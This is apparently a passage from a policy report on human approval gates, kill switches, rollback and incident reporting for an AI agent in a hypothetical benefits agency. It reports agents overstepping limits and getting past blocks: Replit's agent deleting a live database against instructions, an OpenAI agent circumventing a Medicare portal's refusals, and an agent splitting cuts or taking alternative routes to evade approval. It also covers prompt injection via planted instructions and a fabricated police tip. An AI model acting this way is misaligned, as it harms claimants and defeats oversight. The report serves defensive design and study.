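The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the United Kingdom's version of Article 22. Since February 2026, organisations may generally make significant decisions by automated means alone if they inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on health information and other specially protected data, which a benefits agency often handles. The Social Security Act 1998 already allowed a computer to make benefit decisions if an official was responsible for its operation.

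Under the UK Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. If an official approves every payment change without reading it, the agency may therefore be in the same legal position as if nobody had approved the changes.

### How an approval gate works

The employer's wage record for claim 4417 shows the claimant's new earnings. The agent calculates that her weekly payment should fall from 450 to 310 and requests a call to the payment tool.

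The policy decision point applies a fixed rule that every payment change needs approval. The agent has no part in this decision, because if it could mark a change as routine, a planted instruction could get it to do so. The rules should also count related requests together. If only reductions of more than 50 needed approval, the agent could cut a payment by 140 without approval by splitting the cut into three smaller requests.

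The gateway then suspends the call, so nothing reaches the payment system. In Podala Narasimha's design, the reviewer sees who made the request, the agent's reason, the exact arguments and the result of a dry run, which works out the action's effects without carrying it out. For claim 4417, the screen would show the old and new amounts, the date of the first reduced payment, and the wage record behind the change. The gateway should copy the amounts from the suspended call, so that the reviewer sees that the claimant would lose 140 a week even if the agent describes the change as a "minor correction".

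It is less clear whether the reviewer should see the agent's reason for an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that reviews the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from this model so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. Human reviewers may be persuaded too, but without a reason they may struggle to see which rule the agent applied. One compromise is to place the reason below the evidence and label it as the agent's claim.

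An approver who sees the exact arguments of a tool call may still not be able to tell what the action will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for approval to send the file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, and the problem is visible only in the earlier step, when the agent copied the rows.

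The proposed screen shows the user's original restriction, word for word, at the top, with the file's history and the exact action side by side below it. Next comes a one-sentence summary of their combined effect, with links to the supporting log entries. In this case, the summary is that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The facts come from separate software that tracks each file's origin, so the screen doesn't rely on the agent's account. At the benefits agency, a similar screen could warn an official that a letter is going to an address the agent changed two days earlier.

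If the official approves the payment reduction, the gateway makes a fingerprint of the tool and its arguments, using a hash function like the one that protects the action log. The approval covers only a call with that fingerprint, so if the amount later changes from 310 to 130, the gateway will refuse the call. The approval works once and expires after a set time, such as an hour.

The facts may also change while the call waits. If the employer corrects the wage record 20 minutes after the official approves the reduction, the call still matches its fingerprint but is now wrong. The gateway can prevent this by including the wage record's version number in the fingerprint, so any correction cancels the approval.

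If nobody responds before the request expires, the gateway should treat it as refused. It also has to stop the agent from finding another way to do what a user has denied, a problem raised in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions. For example, after a refusal on claim 4417, the agent might update the claimant's employment status, which would make the payment system recalculate her benefit overnight. The gateway should block any call with that effect and return the case to a caseworker.

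The agency also has to decide who may approve an action, and should choose an official who has the authority to change payments and is willing to answer for the result. Complete paperwork can't replace this official's approval. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues explain that evidence can show that the prerequisites for an action are in place, but not that an accountable person has accepted the action. Their system therefore sends some actions to a person even when every required document is present.

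### The reviewers' workload

The table shows the cost of approval at the benefits agency if each one takes two minutes.

| What staff approve | Approvals a day | Reviewer time |
|---|---|---|
| Every letter, record update and payment change | 2,050 | 68 hours 20 minutes |
| Every letter and payment change | 1,050 | 35 hours |
| Payment changes and letters that aren't routine | 150 | 5 hours |
| Payment changes only | 50 | 1 hour 40 minutes |

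Approving everything would take about nine full-time reviewers working 7.5-hour days. Without the agent, caseworkers who handle 30 cases a day would need about 250 hours for the same 1,000 cases. The agency would save almost three-quarters of the staff time if two minutes per approval is enough. At about 7.3 minutes per approval, the saving would disappear. Two minutes may be plenty for comparing a new address with a tenancy agreement, but an official could need half an hour to work out which parent a child lives with.

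Vague rules also add to the workload. In the test on EU and Austrian rules, both human judges would have allowed 80 of the actions outright, but Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' system sent 30 of them for review. If the benefits agency's rules had the same effect, more than a third of harmless actions would wait for an official. The Government of Canada asks departments to plan how much oversight an agent will need, how they will resource it and how they will deal with reviewer fatigue.

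Approval can only reduce errors, not eliminate them. If *e* is the share of proposed actions that are wrong and *q* is the share of those that reviewers catch, the share of proposed actions that are wrong and still go ahead is

*e*(1 − *q*).

With *e* = 2% and *q* = 60%, this is 0.8%. At 50 payment changes a day over 250 working days, reviewers would reduce the number of wrong changes from 250 to 100.

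The agent's error rate, *e*, and the share of errors that reviewers catch, *q*, may not be independent. As an agent improves, its reviewers see fewer errors and may look less carefully. If *e* fell from 2% to 0.5% while *q* fell from 60% to 20%, the agent would make 75% fewer errors, but the rate of errors that pass review would fall only by half, from 0.8% to 0.4%. The remaining errors may also be the hardest to spot.

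The agency can use the same quantities to decide where review is worthwhile. If a mistake takes staff *L* minutes to correct, a review saves *e* × *q* × *L* minutes on average. With *e* = 2% and *q* = 60%, a two-minute review saves more time than it takes if *L* is more than about 167 minutes. A wrong address that staff can restore in ten minutes is well below this threshold, while a wrongful reduction that leads to an appeal is probably above it. But the test leaves out harm to the claimant, so it can justify adding reviews but not removing them from decisions that affect people's rights.

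### Whether reviewers catch errors

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests from an agent, six of which were harmful.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
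| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

More information clearly seems to help. The benefit of reorganising it is uncertain. The adjusted difference in harmful approvals between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval, from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, includes zero. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each screen.

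If the benefits agency's officials did as well with the last screen as the volunteers did, about 60 of the 250 wrong payment changes a year would get through, compared with about 138 with the short description. The officials would also refuse about seven of the 49 correct changes each day, and those cases would go back to caseworkers, causing delay and extra work. But the volunteers were recruited through social media, and half of the requests they saw were harmful, whereas an official who sees one bad payment change a day has less reason to be suspicious.

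A much larger experiment tested reviewers when errors were rare. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study of 1,053 hired testers who were not told what was being measured. Partway through each session, an ordinary approval request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The benefits agency has 50 payment changes a day, so one official who approved them all in a single sitting would reach 50 requests by the end.

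The reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own product. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, so officials who know the claimants and answer for the payments may do better than the testers did. The model did worse in an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, missing 17% of them. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says the model is no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

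In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests, according to Anthropic. Most commands are harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they pay more attention to a whole plan than to its individual steps. It is unclear how far these programming habits carry over to casework. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent tool calls in another Anthropic study, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

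People who receive fewer approval requests don't necessarily review them more carefully. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided on every action separately let through about 40% of those seven. Another group, who first set standing rules to allow, refuse or ask about each kind of action, received an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18 but let through about 60% of the seven.

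Most of these failures came from approvals during the day, not from lax rules. The second group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. An agency that wants a standing rule to protect claimants should therefore make it a refusal wherever it can, because "ask" postpones the decision to a time when staff are busy.

Reports of real failures suggest similar problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of them, users had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests. In 31, the request showed a command without its effect on the files. A payment system that shows an official only "update award, code 7" would likewise hide the effect of the action.

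The research on officials is more mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three survey experiments in the Netherlands, two with members of the public (605 and 904 participants) and one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made a hypothetical personnel decision with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the experiments gave no evidence of automation bias in that sense.

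In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whatever its source. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The researchers think the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to bias. The experiments are reassuring about officials' attitude to machines, but they don't measure how often an official would spot a wrong payment among fifty.

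Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Green argues that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect, so the policies give faulty algorithms a false legitimacy. He argues that they also let agencies and suppliers shift responsibility onto the front-line staff who operate the system. He proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan.

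Green wrote before today's agents existed, and mainly about systems that advise officials. His demand for evidence still seems right, and the newer experiments strengthen the case for it. They also show that how often reviewers catch errors varies considerably with the approval screen, so the failure of a bare "approve" button doesn't prove that all review fails. Apart from any errors it catches, approval gives the claimant a named official to challenge, and in some countries the law requires it.

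The benefits agency can measure how often its officials catch errors the same way it does for its monitors, by adding invented errors to the queue and setting the gateway to block them if an official approves. The invented errors should resemble those the agent actually makes, because officials may catch a payment of zero every time and still miss one based on the wrong month's wages.

### The dispute over the human in the loop

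US officials disagree about whether constant review can last. Rudolf Rojas, an Agriculture Department official, called it "untenable" and said his department no longer has the staff or contract support for it. Will reported that Rojas would give agents minimal privileges and let them work without a person only if the agency had a good risk management framework, had analysed its networks and had a buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside. The agents would report what they had done, and the department would monitor them continuously.

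At the Transportation Department, Ankur Saini oversees technology for several units, including one that handles about 500,000 inspections of road haulage and bus companies a year. He expects the most ambitious uses of agents to require them to work without a person in the loop. Otherwise, he said, "your human will always be your limiting factor", according to FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*. The department thinks many fraudulent companies escape inspection. Requiring a person to approve everything would therefore create a safety risk of its own if it meant fewer inspections.

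Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer at US Customs and Border Protection, takes the opposite view. At the same October event where Rojas spoke, he said a human has "always to be in the loop" and that his agency is taking this approach (MeriTalk, 2026). Phogat considers the security threat from AI real, and argues that whoever hands over a dangerous tool remains responsible for the consequences. His agency holds law-enforcement data, and a mistake there could affect someone's liberty. Melody Bell, an Energy Department official, said "we'll never take the human being out of the equation" at the conference where Saini spoke (FedScoop).

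The two sides disagree less about specific tasks than their general statements suggest. Saini's example was an agent that asks a company for documents, which would resemble the benefits agency's routine letters. He spoke of handing over "benign decisions" while keeping the government's duty to explain itself. Neither he nor Rojas suggested that an agent should revoke a licence or a benefit by itself. Phogat did not say whether a person in the loop must approve each step or could supervise many at once.

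Neither side offered figures. If each of the 500,000 inspections needed one two-minute approval, reviewers would spend about 16,700 hours a year on them, the work of roughly ten full-time staff. A national safety programme might be able to afford that, but ten approvals per inspection would require about a hundred staff. Advocates of having a person approve everything have not shown that reviewers would catch enough errors to justify the cost, and the experiments give reason to doubt it. Critics who would remove the person have also not shown that monitoring works better, and it produces many false alarms when failures are rare.

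The argument that human approval takes too much staff time is strong for actions that are harmless and easy to undo, where the mistakes prevented may not justify two minutes of review. It is weak for payment changes, which make up less than 3% of the actions the benefits agency could send for approval and take 100 minutes a day to review. An agency that can't spare that time should not let an AI agent change payments.

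### Options between full approval and none

In sampling, staff check a random selection of actions. If they check 50 of the 1,000 daily record updates, they will see only about 5% of the errors. But if 2% of updates are wrong, each day's sample has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of including at least one error, and 20 days' samples will include about 20 errors. Sampling is therefore useful for estimating an error rate or finding a fault that affects many cases, but it does little to protect any one claimant. The agent must not be able to tell which cases are in the sample.

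Batch review puts similar actions on one screen. If a landlord raises rents, the agent might propose 400 updates for its tenants. The screen could show that 396 increases are close to 6% and highlight the four that aren't. An official who spends 20 minutes on the batch and two minutes on each exception needs 28 minutes, whereas 400 separate approvals at two minutes each would take over 13 hours. Each approval should cover a fixed list, with a fingerprint of the whole list so that nobody can add updates afterwards. Officials will still miss an error that resembles the other updates, so batches suit actions that staff can reverse.

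An agency can also approve a plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) includes this among its remedies for fatigue. Judging by Claude Code's users, people seem to read plans more critically than individual steps. However, an official approves the plan before the agent has read the claimant's documents, so the policy decision point has to reject any later action that departs from it. The plan must be specific for this to protect anyone, and "adjust the payment" would be too vague.

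Escalation by confidence sends an action to a person only when the system is unsure. Safin and Balta describe a public-sector organisation that uses agents to sort incoming emails, PDFs and receipts, summarise them and forward them to the right unit. At first, a domain expert had to confirm each item before the agents forwarded it. As the classifier became more accurate, the organisation began sending only low-confidence items to an expert.

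This is a useful precedent, but Safin and Balta give no error rates and don't say how much confidence the organisation required. Mistakes were also easier to catch and contain in that setting, because each item went to a colleague who could notice that it was in the wrong place, and the agent could not write to the official case record. By contrast, a claimant whose payment is reduced by mistake may not notice until the rent is due.

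Confidence is also a poor guide to some failures. A model that invents a wage figure may assign it as much confidence as a real one, and a planted instruction can lead an agent to choose the wrong bank account with full confidence. The benefits agency could use low confidence to send some of its 900 routine letters to staff, but it should not exempt a payment change from approval because the model's confidence is high. Similarly, a second model that reviews actions, like Anthropic's, can safely add reviews to those the fixed rules require but should not remove any.

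Rojas seems to mean review after the fact when he says that agents should report back. Such review suits record updates if staff check the new value before anything else depends on it. If the payment system recalculates benefits at midnight, a check at 4 pm can prevent a wrong payment, while one the next morning can only start the work of reversing it. The 4 pm check would be too late for a letter that went out at noon. Write staging helps by giving staff time to check an action before it becomes final.

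If ten of the benefits agency's daily record updates change bank details and each check takes two minutes, the agency could combine these options as follows.

| Action | Number a day | Review | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment changes | 50 | Approve each one in advance | 100 minutes |
| Letters that aren't routine | 100 | Approve each one in advance | 200 minutes |
| Changes to bank details | 10 | Approve each one in advance | 20 minutes |
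| Other record updates | 990 | Check a random 50 before the overnight payment run | 100 minutes |
| Routine letters | 900 | Check a random 40 before the 5 pm post | 80 minutes |

This comes to 250 checks and 500 minutes a day, or a little more than one full-time reviewer instead of nine. The agency should still divide the work among several officials, so that nobody approves 50 payment changes in a row. If a sample contains a serious error, staff should hold the rest of that day's letters or updates until they know how many others it affects.

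## Stopping the agent, undoing its actions and reporting incidents

Before staff can hold back a day's letters or updates, they have to stop the agent from producing more. The Government of Canada includes this in a principle it calls recoverability, which says staff should be able to pause or stop an agent and quickly return it to a safe and stable state. Designers should also assume that someone will eventually compromise an agent, its tools or its credentials.

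### What a working stop requires

Suppose a caseworker at the benefits agency notices that the agent has been misreading tenancy agreements and recording the landlord's address as the claimant's. Typing "stop" into the agent's conversation might not stop it immediately, because the model would process the message as more text and might finish its current batch first. The Government of Canada therefore wants a "kill switch" outside the agent. At the benefits agency, the switch should act on the gateway in front of the tools, which would then refuse every call from the agent, even if the model kept trying.

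The gateway can't block calls that bypass it, such as those made with an unexpired token or a password from an old case note. So the agency must also cancel the agent's tokens, set each tool to reject the agent's identity and change any passwords the agent may have seen. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop discussed the same problem. Isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can reach several connected services.

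The agent's sub-agents have to stop too. If each token identifies the whole chain of agents behind it, the agency can revoke in one step all the tokens that descend from the main agent.

Some of the agent's work will continue after staff stop it. By 3 pm it has written about 750 of the day's 1,000 letters, and if the agency holds letters for the 5 pm post, all 750 are in a print queue that runs without the agent. The payment system will also recalculate benefits overnight from the values the agent has left in the records. Staff need to freeze the print queue and the recalculation, along with approved actions that the gateway hasn't yet carried out and any scheduled job that would restart the agent the next morning.

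A stop can also leave a case half finished. When a child moves from her father's household to her mother's, the agent removes her from one claim and adds her to the other. If the stop comes between the two updates, neither parent receives the child payment. The database can prevent this by saving both updates or neither. It can't do the same for a letter and a payment change, because the letter may already be in the post. If the agent stops between those two steps, the software should mark the case as unfinished, alert a caseworker and keep paying the last amount an official approved, because the family could miss its rent if payments were suspended.

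The agency also needs to decide who may order a stop. An FBI campaign on cyber defence advises organisations to decide in advance who can act in an emergency, according to MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign*. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), the security researcher Florian Roth says an alert can arrive in seconds while deciding to take a live system offline takes an hour. Both were discussing outside attackers, but an agency could face the same delay when its own agent misbehaves. The benefits agency should let any caseworker pause the agent, but let only senior officials restart it.

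Stopping the agent unnecessarily also disrupts casework, because without it the agency would need about 34 caseworkers to handle its 1,000 daily cases. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that organisations that can't tell how far an incident extends may suspend far more than they need to. If staff can see from the log that only address updates are wrong, they can block the address-update tool and let the agent continue to summarise files. If they can't tell what is affected, they should stop the agent completely.

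### The damage done before a stop

The number of actions an agent takes before it stops is

actions per minute × (minutes to detect + minutes to decide + minutes to halt).

The benefits agency's agent makes 1,000 record updates in an eight-hour day, or about 2.1 a minute. If an alarm takes five minutes, the decision to halt the agent takes an hour and the halt itself takes two minutes, the agent makes about 140 more updates before it stops. The table compares this with a faster and a slower response, and with a malfunctioning agent that attempts 60 updates a minute.

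| Response | Time | Updates at normal speed | Updates at 60 a minute | Updates at 60 a minute, with a cap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule stops the agent | 2 minutes | 4 | 120 | 10 |
| An alarm sounds and staff take an hour to decide | 67 minutes | 140 | 4,020 | 335 |
| Staff notice at the end of the day | 8 hours | 1,000 | 28,800 | 2,400 |

In the middle row, most of the damage happens while staff are deciding what to do. Participants in NIST's workshop warned that agents' failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that operators write a policy that sets the response to each defined scenario, and build software that enforces it automatically. For example, the benefits agency's gateway could automatically pause the agent as soon as it tried to use a decoy password.

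If one in ten of the 140 updates relied on a tenancy agreement, 14 claimants would wrongly have their landlord's address on file. Staff would have to check all 140 updates to find the 14 errors, which would take 4 hours 40 minutes at two minutes each.

The cap of five updates a minute doesn't stop these mistakes, because the agent makes them at normal speed. A limit on totals might catch them. If the gateway allowed only five claims a day to be moved to one address, it would stop the agent at a large landlord's sixth tenant. A similar limit on the number of claims paid into one bank account would catch some fraud.

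Limits on amounts restrict the damage the agent can do in one action and across many. The agency could cap each of the agent's payment reductions at 150 a week, and the combined total of the reductions it makes in a day at 5,000 a week. The cut of 140 on claim 4417 would fall within the first limit but still need an official's approval. A caseworker would have to make any cut above 150 without the agent. Even if officials approved every request without reading it, the second limit would restrict how much claimants could lose from one day's work.

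### Undoing and compensating

Once the agent has stopped, staff have to repair what it did. They can undo some actions completely, but for others they can only compensate the person affected, and for a few they can do neither.

| Mistake | Remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong address in a record | Undo: restore the old value | Letters already sent to the wrong address |
| Payment too low | Compensate: pay the arrears | Late rent and overdraft charges |
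| Payment to the wrong account | Compensate: pay the claimant again and try to recover the money | A loss to the agency if the money has gone |
| Private file disclosed | Neither: warn the person affected | The recipient still has the information |

Undoing an agent's change to a record is simple only if nobody has changed the record since. Suppose the agent changes the address in a record, creating version 12, and a caseworker then adds a phone number, creating version 13. If staff restore the whole record to version 11, they lose the phone number. They should use the action log to list the fields the agent changed, restore those that nobody has changed since, and save each old value as a new version to preserve the history. A caseworker can decide the correct value for any field that was changed again after the agent's edit.

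In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem developed a way to compensate for database jobs that fail partway. They divided a long job, which they called a saga, into steps and paired each step with another that compensated for it. If the job failed partway, the software ran the compensating steps in reverse order. At the benefits agency, if a weekly payment is mistakenly cut from 450 to 310 for three weeks, the compensating step is to restore the old amount and pay arrears of 3 × 140 = 420. This doesn't cover any overdraft charge the claimant incurred unless the agency has planned for that too.

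The agency should therefore write down the compensating step for an action before it lets the agent take that action alone. If nobody can think of an adequate step, the action should continue to require human approval or be left to staff. Where a full undo is impossible, the Government of Canada suggests previews, human approval and clear ways to withdraw or correct a result. It also wants legal reviews to identify uses for which an agent would be inappropriate because no one could reverse its actions.

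### Delaying the effect

An agency can avoid some repairs to its records with a staged commit, a form of the write staging that Safin and Balta propose. Software holds the agent's updates for a set time and checks them together, which could reveal that several claimants have the same new address. It then copies the updates into the official record unless someone has stopped them.

The delay has to be longer than the agency takes to detect a mistake and halt the agent. With a response time of 67 minutes, a two-hour delay would keep all 140 updates out of the official record. A fixed 5 pm post protects less consistently, because a letter written at 9 am waits eight hours and one written at 4.55 pm waits only five minutes. If the agency required every letter to wait at least two hours, about 250 letters a day would miss the post and go out a day late.

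Some changes should take effect without delay. If a claimant asks the agency to hide her address from a violent former partner, a two-hour delay could expose her to the danger she reported. The agency can let the agent add such a restriction immediately but allow only an official to remove it.

### Deleted data and separate backups

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent when the agent deleted his live database. By his account, the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies, and he had told the agent to make no further changes. The agent told him it couldn't restore the data, but he tried Replit's rollback function and recovered it.

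Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development databases from live ones. With the databases separated, an agent working on a program can destroy only test data. Replit already had a saved copy, which made the loss temporary after the other safeguards had failed. Lemkin's instruction was not a safeguard, because the agent still had the power to delete.

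A backup protects the benefits agency's data only if the agent can't delete the backup too. The agency should keep its backups under a separate account that the agent can't access, with at least one copy offline. Roth considers offline backups a basic security measure.

The backup also has to be recent. Suppose the agency copies its database at midnight and the agent deletes the database at 3 pm. The copy would lack the 750 updates made since midnight. The action log couldn't supply them, because it leaves out the new addresses. The database therefore needs its own record of changes, stored with the backups, which staff can replay up to the minute before the deletion. They should practise restoring the database on a spare machine, or they may discover during an emergency that the backup doesn't work.

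### The ten incident practices

NIST, NSA and CISA divide the ten practices they published on 16 October into five stages. The table lists the main recommendations for each stage, drawn from the original document and National Law Review's summary.

| Stage | Practice | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Limit access and network connections; build ways to block or terminate an agent quickly |
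| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and personnel readiness | Score severity, run drills and create a channel for reports from outsiders |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Watch the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network |
| Detect | 4. Validate and secure monitors | Attack the monitors in tests and keep agents from interfering with them |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Save logs and the model itself; have people verify the key facts |
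| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Stop the affected agents, pause similar ones and revoke credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Rebuild from clean copies and test every control |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Notify them and share timelines and transcripts |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Meet legal duties, then report voluntarily to NIST and NSA |
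| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Publish details as early as feasible, where appropriate |

For the seventh practice, the three agencies suggest replaying an incident to check that the strengthened controls would have caught it. This would be especially useful to the benefits agency, whose staff could give the agent the same tenancy agreements in the test sandbox and see whether the new limit on shared addresses stops it. They would then record what risk remains and who accepted it. According to The Vanguard USA, agents should resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. Until then, the benefits agency could return its agent to an earlier stage.

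*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the practices also warn against relying only on AI systems to restrain other AI systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier developers had come to do almost that, because they have too much data for people to read.

Much of the document is for developers. For example, one recommendation covers how to recover from an incident during training without teaching the model to repeat or conceal its behaviour. A benefits agency that rents a finished model cannot do this.

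The definition of a control incident also leaves out many of the failures an agency would face. It covers only significant uninstructed actions. An agent that logs in to an address register with a password it found would count, but one that follows an instruction planted in a doctor's letter would not. The three agencies note that the AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. Following the planted instruction would therefore still be a cybersecurity incident. An agent that invents a wage figure by mistake probably causes neither kind of incident, though the claimant may lose more money than in either of the other cases.

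The benefits agency should use one internal reporting form for all three, and decide afterwards which outside bodies to tell. Otherwise staff would have to determine why the agent acted before they knew whether to report it.

### Complaints from the receiving end

The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar argues that the document serves the victims of AI agents poorly. He says that between July and October, four developers disclosed roughly 30 incidents in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, and that about half of these reached an outside party. The affected organisations were not training or evaluating agents at the time, so they were outside the document's main audience. He puts the true number of incidents at over 80, but this is his own tally and his company sells security services.

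He also objects that the document excludes prompt injection and that its list of things to monitor omits identities and access tokens. A deployed agent acts through its tokens, and the organisation that owns the affected system can often see them being used when the developer can't. The document also tells a developer to revoke the credentials it controls, which leaves the victim to find and cancel any others.

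The complaint about identity is the strongest for a government agency, though the document covers credentials in its practices on preparation and response. The exclusion of prompt injection matters less, because rules on cybersecurity incidents already apply to such attacks. Under the document, developers should also accept reports from outsiders and notify affected parties, but it is voluntary, so a victim can't insist on either.

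NIST's published plans partly answer the criticism. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST has said future phases may address agentic AI, but this again refers to training and evaluation. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) is more promising. The future work it lists includes updating NIST's general guidance on incident response and dividing responsibilities more clearly among developers, deployers and users. MeriTalk reports that the update may have a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, which could cover the invented wage figure.

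### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. This is the best-documented case of an AI agent breaking into a government system. Services Australia, which is responsible for the portal, had not deployed the agent and had no switch to stop it.

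The agent began by using the portal as researchers ordinarily do. When the portal blocked some information, the agent found a way around the block and reached non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept no for an answer". OpenAI said the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records. According to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026), Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the portal held no individual claims, bank details or medical histories. He called the impact relatively minor.

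Albanese first warned that the agent might have affected three other health-related websites. Marles later said that the agent's activity on three other government sites appeared normal and involved only public information.

OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. It found the activity during a review it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The government's own systems had not detected the breach either, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why. A breach of a claims database that went unnoticed for as long could put people in danger before anyone warned them.

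One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company said the tip went undetected for 72 days, according to TechRadar.

A US Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report incidents within 72 hours. That deadline might not have produced a much earlier warning. If it runs from when the developer discovers an incident, a developer that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report. If OpenAI had been required to review its agents' outside activity every week and report suspected intrusions within 72 hours, the government would have known about the breach by 28 June at the latest, provided the review caught it.

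Governments could put such duties into their contracts with AI suppliers. Participants in NIST's workshop called for stronger contract terms on incident notification, and National Law Review advises companies to check their terms on notice and cooperation with developers. To have helped in the Medicare case, a contract would have had to:

- cover everything the supplier's agents do to any government system, including during the supplier's own research and testing;
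- require the supplier to look for such activity, and to report a suspicion before it finishes investigating;
- name a security contact on each side who can act on a report at any hour;
- oblige the supplier to preserve and hand over the agent's transcript, a timeline and a list of the files it reached.

A contract with one supplier doesn't protect an agency against another supplier's agents, so only a law could impose these duties on every developer. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws against unauthorised intrusion. Enforcing criminal law might deter carelessness, but agencies would still need another way to learn that an intrusion had happened.

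Agencies can also reduce their dependence on such warnings. After the breach, Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, asked for the ageing portal's data to be moved to the government's better-protected open-data site. The portal had refused some of the agent's requests on 18 June. If it logged those refusals, an alarm for repeated refusals followed by access to a non-public file could have alerted Services Australia that day.

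## The evidence that would justify more autonomy

An agency that can stop its agent quickly and repair the damage can risk giving it somewhat more authority. It still needs to know how often the agent goes wrong and whether the agent's record predicts how it will act with less supervision. Cheng and colleagues argue that an agent should move up a stage only when it has demonstrated reliability. It is hard to decide how much reliability is enough and what would demonstrate it.

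### What to measure

A claim that an agent is "99% accurate" can't support a decision, because it doesn't specify what counts as an error or which cases it covers. Cuneo and colleagues want each requirement to state the claim, the test method, the pass mark, the population of cases, the workload, the version and the treatment of uncertainty. At the benefits agency, one requirement might be that the 2 November version of the agent makes a serious error in fewer than 1 in 10,000 ordinary record updates while handling 1,000 cases a day. The agency would have to establish this with 95% confidence by having officials compare each update with the claimant's documents.

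The agency should define what counts as a serious error for each type of action before it collects results. Otherwise, staff who want the agent to pass may be tempted to classify its worst mistakes as minor.

| Action | Serious error | Out-of-scope attempt | Aim of a planted instruction in tests | Recovery is complete when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a record | Private details reach someone who may not have them | Opening a claim outside the task | Copy a hidden address into a summary | The agency has warned everyone affected |
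| Update a record | A payment or letter relies on a wrong value | Changing a field the task doesn't cover | Replace the bank account | The right value is back |
| Send a letter | It refuses a valid claim or discloses another person's details | Writing to someone outside the case | Add the mother's address | The claimant has a correct letter |
| Change a payment | The rules don't support the new amount | Splitting a cut to avoid approval | Pay a stranger | The claimant has any arrears |

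The agency should count out-of-scope attempts even when the policy decision point refuses them, because the next control may have a gap. Some attempts are innocent, such as a request for a record that the task required but someone forgot to permit. Staff should separately count cases where the agent tried another route after a refusal.

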